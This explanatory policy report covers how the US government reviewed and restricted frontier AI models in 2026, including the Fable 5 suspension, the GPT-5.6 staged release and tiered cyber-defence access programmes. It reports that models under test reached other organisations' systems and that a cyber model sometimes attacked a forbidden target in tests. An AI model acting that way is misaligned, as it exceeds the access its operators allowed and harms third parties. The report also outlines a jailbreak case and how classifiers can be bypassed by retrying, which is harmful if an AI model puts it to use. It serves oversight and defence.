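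Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Test results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the version customers get. But testers then find problems late, when the developer has less time to fix them and its staff may have been using the model for months. For example, a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

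The reports agree that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Apparently, it also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

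The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the reasons for testing before release, because no one can recall an open-weight model once it is out. It matters less for Chinese models, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer them anyway. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), one lobbyist said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open models. The government can download and test such models after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then anyone else can download them too.

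American developers of open models are unsure whether the exclusion helps them. They have one less step before release, but Nolan reports concern that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

Several basic facts are still unknown, including who the trusted partners are and whether they can include foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a public-records request for the framework's text. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House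 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Which models has the government reviewed?

By late August, there was no public evidence that any model had gone through the new framework. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was having many conversations with developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

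Agencies may also have access to a model in order to use it rather than review it. The NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that obtains a model under that memorandum is a customer, and its use of the model is little evidence of whether anyone has tested it for the purposes of Executive Order 14409.

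In June, before the framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly in July.

CAISI's reports used to be another source of information about government testing. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports from June that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. By November it had stopped, and it had no permanent head, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The lack of a public statement from CAISI or the NSA is therefore poor evidence that no review has taken place. Semafor's *White House silent on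 public release of its AI framework* reported before the August briefing that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so much of the testing may still go through the older route.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers the companies' own controls and auditors. It does not give the government access to unreleased models or require companies to submit models for review.

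Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that the signatories promised. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and to keep the models out of computer systems they are not supposed to reach. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

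Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the Accord's promise about computer systems with a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test had reached other organisations' systems. The Accord therefore covers a danger that a review shortly before release can miss. It is also broader than the review because it covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking.

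National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the Accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't set detailed standards for what an auditor must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring thinks this could raise antitrust concerns, as plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

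On 3 December the White House met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and announced dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. None of these dates requires a company to give the government a model.

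Federal checks on the companies' claims may come later. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate policy, with a report due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The group's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said it was considering how officials could verify the companies' safety claims for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under one arrangement he discussed, outside auditors would report to company boards, and the government would still be able to check compliance and take enforcement action.

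## What happened when the US government restricted models in 2026?

The US government first limited access to frontier models in June 2026, about two months before officials finished the framework for the voluntary review. It ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners, and it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, although it is unclear how far that was the government's decision.

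### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer such blocks, and Anthropic released it only to Project Glasswing partners.

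In April, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough to publicly release such a capable model. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, UK AISI and private testers helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told the government about the planned release several times and the government did not object.

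Security officials were already uneasy about who had access to the Mythos models. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had begun extending Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries (Mint, *India gets access to Claude Mythos*). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the June order without being its only cause.

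Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

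The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. According to Business Recorder, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

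Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the restricted models without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

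Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. 9to5Mac reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and new ones ran on Opus 4.8 or the user's chosen default model. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software got errors until they switched to another model. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### How serious was the bypass?

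Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws as few, minor and previously known. It did not mention the exploit code there, but did in its longer account of 30 June.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because of what the underlying model can do.

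Anthropic examined what had come through the hole and tested whether less capable models could do the same things. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

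Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, since someone else might have used the technique to get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. But the government at first gave the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little evidence to compare with Anthropic's account.

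The two sides also had no common scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon technique, the technique adds little to existing tools and would score low on that measure. But Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple, which could raise its score on the last two.

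### How the suspension ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer can currently build.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time and to bring back licensing, The State of AI reports. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted a known list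 of users more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards to prevent misuse by the general public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after just under 19 days offline. According to The Decoder, Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American group while Anthropic worked with the government on expanding access. So officials still had influence over who got Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

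The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained, working closely with the government, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but this figure does not show how well it would block other techniques. Someone might also get past the classifier by trying repeatedly. If it missed exactly 1 percent of attempts at random, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

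CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published that finding. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which officials had found inadequate on 12 June.

Anthropic had already built a wide safety margin into Fable 5, designing its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The new classifier flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging, so more of them are wrongly refused. Anthropic gave no figure for these errors to compare with the 99 percent, so the number of harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one is unknown. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, some users complained that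 coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The biology refusals may have had another cause, since the new classifier targets hacking.

The blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are accurate, the fix inconvenienced programmers and did little to limit attackers.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign staff to work beside the government's testers and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another sudden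 shutdown could have interfered with the sale.

### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science office then asked the company to limit the launch. A source told Axios they stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman also spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

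The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. About 20 companies took part, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI had known that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected to start with so few partners or to need approval for each one.

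The strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the components of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated its hacking ability "High" rather than "Critical", the top level in the company's risk framework.

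The limit also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public. This seems to weaken the case for holding Terra back, but overall performance is an imperfect guide to hacking ability, and OpenAI rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity.

CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cited a source who said on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models. OpenAI released all three to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The source did not describe CAISI's results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests led to any changes.

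A White House official denied that the government had given permission, telling Axios that companies don't need it and the government doesn't grant it. That seems legally correct, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But the request came within two weeks of an order that had forced a competitor's best models off the market. After that order, one person familiar with the matter had told Axios that companies would not dare to defy the White House and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

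GPT-5.6's users also got stricter safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of OpenAI's earlier models. The company acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless work, and it lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model. It had described its safeguards in similar terms when the preview began, so the government's tests in July probably did not cause the stricter blocking.

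### Mythos 5.1: American organisations first

In August Anthropic gave more customers indirect access to Mythos 5. Businesses on its enterprise plans could use the model to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They could not give the model their own instructions, which makes it hard to use for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds that the company was still expanding direct access through Glasswing, together with the US government.

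On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of the next model. Fable 5.1 went to the public, while Mythos 5.1 went only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). No known government order required this limit. Officials may have asked for it, or Anthropic may have decided on its own to avoid another argument about foreign partners.

Access widened on 6 October, five weeks after the launch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a programme with three levels of access, and that existing Glasswing members would move into one of them. Anthropic did not say in that announcement whether organisations outside the United States could qualify. By late November it had released a successor, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to "vetted organizations" without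 mentioning nationality. The American-only stage may have ended in October, but there is no clear date.

### How the cases compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary, by a binding order | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Anthropic; the government's part is unclear |
| Stage | Three days after release | Before release | At release |
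| Warning | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account; officials describe hours of talks that day | About a month of previews, but the strict terms came as a surprise | Not known |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; from 26 June, more than 100 US institutions for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies | Certain US organisations |
| How long | Fable 5: 12 June to 1 July. Mythos 5: 12 to 26 June for the approved institutions, longer for others | 26 June to 9 July | 1 September to 6 October, possibly longer for foreign organisations |
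| What ended it | A new classifier and promises of closer cooperation | CAISI's tests and meetings with officials | Anthropic opened applications |

The government issued a binding order in June, about a day after Jassy's call, and lifted it 18 days later. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days, but officials had already been seeing the model for a month when it began, so the whole process took about six weeks.

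The later the government stepped in, the more disruption it caused. Fable 5's users lost a model they had started to rely on, while most people waiting for GPT-5.6 only had to use an older model for two more weeks. This is a good argument for raising objections before release. But early contact did not prevent the Fable 5 shutdown. The government knew the release date and had helped test the safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass after the launch. Officials also had no published rule for which findings should stop a release, so Anthropic could not have known in advance which ones would.

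Nobody has published an estimate of the harm the restrictions caused. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but that is how many could use it, not how many did in three days. The restrictions also hurt defenders, since Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. They probably still had the older Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

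The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody can observe the attacks that might have happened. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. That fits the company's view that the danger was small, but three days is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and trace it back to the model. A lack of attacks in the second half of June would not settle the question either, because the order could have prevented them or there could have been none to prevent. Attackers could also have used other models that were still on sale.

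These few cases can't show how much officials were responding to a model's danger and how much to the politics around it. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since the winter, and it treated OpenAI more gently. But OpenAI had also cooperated earlier, and nobody had reported a bypass of its unreleased model. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not only punishing Anthropic.

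Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. When the order arrived in June, the company should therefore have had a record of nearly everything users had asked since the launch. By searching those records, Anthropic could have learned whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers had used the technique, and what they had got from it.

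## How does a staged release work, and does it help defenders?

A staged release is meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run such programmes since spring 2026. Their models have found tens of thousands of possible flaws, but people have fixed far fewer. Companies with their own security engineers have benefited most, while the volunteers who maintain much open-source software have struggled to keep up with the reports.

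### Levels of access

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer blocks on security work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. They could use it for tasks such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

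OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two requests. The first is to write a working exploit for a flaw that is already public. The standard version refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected software. The version for vetted defenders writes the exploit, along with a vulnerable practice server to try it on. The second request is to run the exploit against a live website. The version for vetted defenders refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber does it.

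OpenAI did not intend this first preview to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so the level of access affected which requests the model refused more than how capable it was.

In August OpenAI introduced two levels in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen security requests, though the models can still refuse because of their training. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

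OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 percent. Blue access is therefore barely different from public access for this kind of work. But OpenAI intends most of these requests for Red, so the test does not measure how much Blue helps with routine defence.

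GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, went to selected Red customers first, and OpenAI plans to extend it to the rest. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it outperformed GPT-6 Astra, the general model it came from, on most security tasks, including ones that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical".

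Anthropic began by choosing organisations. It says Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The expansion that made US security officials uneasy came later. Separately, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its public models without some safeguards. The three-level programme that Anthropic opened in October brought it closer to OpenAI's approach.

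Customers who use Mythos 5 through Claude Security get only the results of its scans. Anthropic is building the model into other companies' security products in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This limits defenders, who cannot ask the model to try a new idea.

### Checks on approved users

Vetting makes it harder to pose as a legitimate security firm, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. OpenAI assesses Daybreak applications on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users must also attest that their work is authorised.

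Attackers have reason to steal an honest defender's account, so OpenAI has tightened its login rules. From September, it required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. For high-risk tools in Daybreak Red, it also limits which internet addresses customers can connect from, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

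After a company is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then switches on reduced refusals for a request. OpenAI monitors use of the programme and encourages customers to use an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before the model carries them out.

That reviewer is there partly because a model can attack the wrong system even when its user is honest. In a test that placed a forbidden target within the model's reach, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone 99.93 percent of the time, compared with 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The older model failed about one test in 18, a high rate for a tool that companies may run thousands of times.

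The rules for widening access are vague. In May, OpenAI expected to admit more people as its identity checks and monitoring improved, but it gave no date or threshold. Withdrawing access is technically simple, but users keep any exploits the model has already written for them.

### Tiers based on measured ability

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) proposes a more systematic scheme, in which a developer would test each version of a hacking agent on standard benchmarks and assign it to a release tier based on its ability. The tier would determine where and how the agent could operate.

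Agents built for attack would stay inside cyber ranges, cut off from the public internet. Tamper-evident logs would record every tool they used. Developers would use records of the agents' attacks to train separate agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws. They could then release these defensive agents widely.

Tying access tiers to benchmark scores would make releases more predictable. OpenAI already rates its models by risk, but it decides for itself what a rating means for access. However, Zhuo and colleagues do not say what scores should separate the tiers they propose, and a model's tier could depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. In their own survey, the best agents scored 0.2 percent on one benchmark of attack generation and 54.5 percent on another.

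The defensive-only agents may also be hard to build, since Mythos Preview's skills in attack and defence developed together. If the strongest agents were always kept in the cyber range, defenders could not use them to test live networks, which is one of Daybreak Red's purposes.

### Flaws found, confirmed, disclosed and patched

Reports about these programmes count software flaws at four stages. A model *finds* a possible flaw, which may not be real. An expert *confirms* it by reproducing the problem. Someone *discloses* it to the software's maintainers, sometimes without confirming it first. The maintainers *patch* it by releasing a fix, which users still have to install.

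| | Found | Confirmed | Disclosed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan of open-source software, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | 5,087 | 629 |
| Glasswing's first month, mainly partners' own software, to 22 May | More than 10,000, high or critical severity only | No public total | No public total | No public total |
| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, November | 2,308 candidates | 1,726 reproduced | Total unclear | Accounts differ |
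| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, November | At least 81 | 81, all high severity | 81 | "Many" |

The first row comes from an Anthropic dashboard (2026) that covers all Claude models, not only the restricted ones. Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws disclosed to them, up from 6 percent in May. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the disclosed flaws to maintainers without an outside check, so the disclosed flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones.

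Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, considers the results a "staggering failure". In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard's total, however, rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Garrity had already pointed out in September that the ledger and the dashboard did not match. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure of the true number, but 15 new fixes is probably far too low.

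Duplicates jumped from two to more than 1,600, which mostly shows that Anthropic had counted some bugs twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump gives little support to Garrity's further inference that other people are finding the flaws first.

The low total also leaves out most of what Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic says Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the whole ledger lists.

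Daybreak has no comparable running total. GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites one report that developers had patched all of these and another that OpenAI had prepared patches, which the Linux project may not have released. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws.

It is also hard to tell how much of this work needed a restricted model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Some evidence supports him. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

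Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite. It found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, although it may also have searched harder. GPT-6 Cyber then found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox after several generations of models had already examined it. Each stronger model may therefore find new flaws for defenders to fix, even in software they have checked carefully.

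Fixing a flaw in time can make an attacker's work useless. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, presumably because at least some of them had been relying on that flaw. GPT-5.5 was already public, so this shows the value of using a model early more than that of restricting it.

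### Why fixing takes longer than finding

The first bottleneck is checking the reports. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each candidate flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed about one candidate in six. They had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 disclosures had gone through this process. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws someone had already reported, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

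The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

Anthropic can move faster by skipping the check, but then the maintainers have to do it. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of these reports. They had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to judge the other nine. Curl is only one project, but its maintainers had to spend time on 19 false alarms, even though they had agreed to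 receive the reports.

OpenAI pays for more human help in Patch the Planet, an open-source project it runs with the security company Trail of Bits. Engineers reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and write patches before contacting the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, with 64 proposed code changes and 51 other reports across 19 projects. This makes the maintainers' work easier, but it requires dozens of skilled engineers.

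The next limit is maintainers' time. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need longer to design patches. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out bugs that still had no patch. Even two weeks is longer than the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview, so a preview that short gives maintainers time to do little more than start patching.

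Companies with paid staff can move faster. Google has patched 62 Chrome flaws that an unreleased Claude model found, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Models can also write patches, and there are signs that this is helping. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* adds that the number of flaws disclosed each month across all software had more than doubled since the start of the year.

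Each of those flaws can mean another patch to install. A hospital can't restart a scanner while doctors are using it, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Some old equipment gets no patches because its maker has stopped supporting it. Publishing a patch can temporarily raise the risk for these owners.

For serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the time it normally gives software makers before publishing from 90 days to 30. It argues that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs, so keeping them secret for long no longer protects users as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) notes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, where Anthropic will agree a timetable with the maker.

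### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

When several AI companies scan the same software, its maintainers can get the same report many times. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant partly to reduce this duplication. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up, and the White House announced it on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

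In August CISA and the Treasury launched the software behind it. Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Those that qualify become cases in VINCE, the system CISA already used to tell software makers about flaws privately, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The government also wants to send confirmed findings to critical infrastructure operators sooner.

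Gold Eagle could save maintainers time, since it is supposed to filter out many of the problems with Anthropic's reports, but it cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, the administration had not said how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). This is a serious gap, because a list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be very useful to a foreign spy agency.

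Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. There is no known public count of the reports it has handled or the patches it has sped up, so its effect is unclear.

### Defenders who are left out

Glasswing's first partners were organisations whose software many others depend on. This makes sense if access is scarce, because one fix in a common program protects everyone who installs it, including small firms and foreign users without access to the model. But it doesn't protect software that a small company wrote for itself, or a badly configured server. OpenAI is interested in how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which also seems likely to favour large organisations.

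Small defenders have other options. Individuals can apply for Daybreak, and publicly available models can already find many flaws. A small hospital may have nobody who could use a restricted model, and could benefit more from help installing patches. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support security workers who protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

More access could make things worse for volunteer maintainers if it only brings them more bug reports. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, which pay for using a model but don't give volunteers more time. Anthropic's support for Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports, is closer to what maintainers have asked for.

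Foreign defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as Glasswing's foreign partners did in June. A government may reasonably worry that some foreign partners have ties to hostile states. But American companies use software that foreigners maintain, so shutting out those maintainers can leave flaws in American systems.

### Leaks and refusals

Each additional user adds to the risk of a leak. Zhuo and colleagues warn that restricted models can leak and that other people can copy or rebuild them. If a programme has 3,000 accounts and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 95 percent. Operators of a programme with thousands of users should therefore expect to lose control of an account at some point and be ready to notice quickly.

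A stolen account is much less serious than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can close the account. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal. But they don't stop an approved employee who misuses the model, so the developer has to rely on monitoring to catch that person. Letting customers see only the results of a scan limits what such an employee can do.

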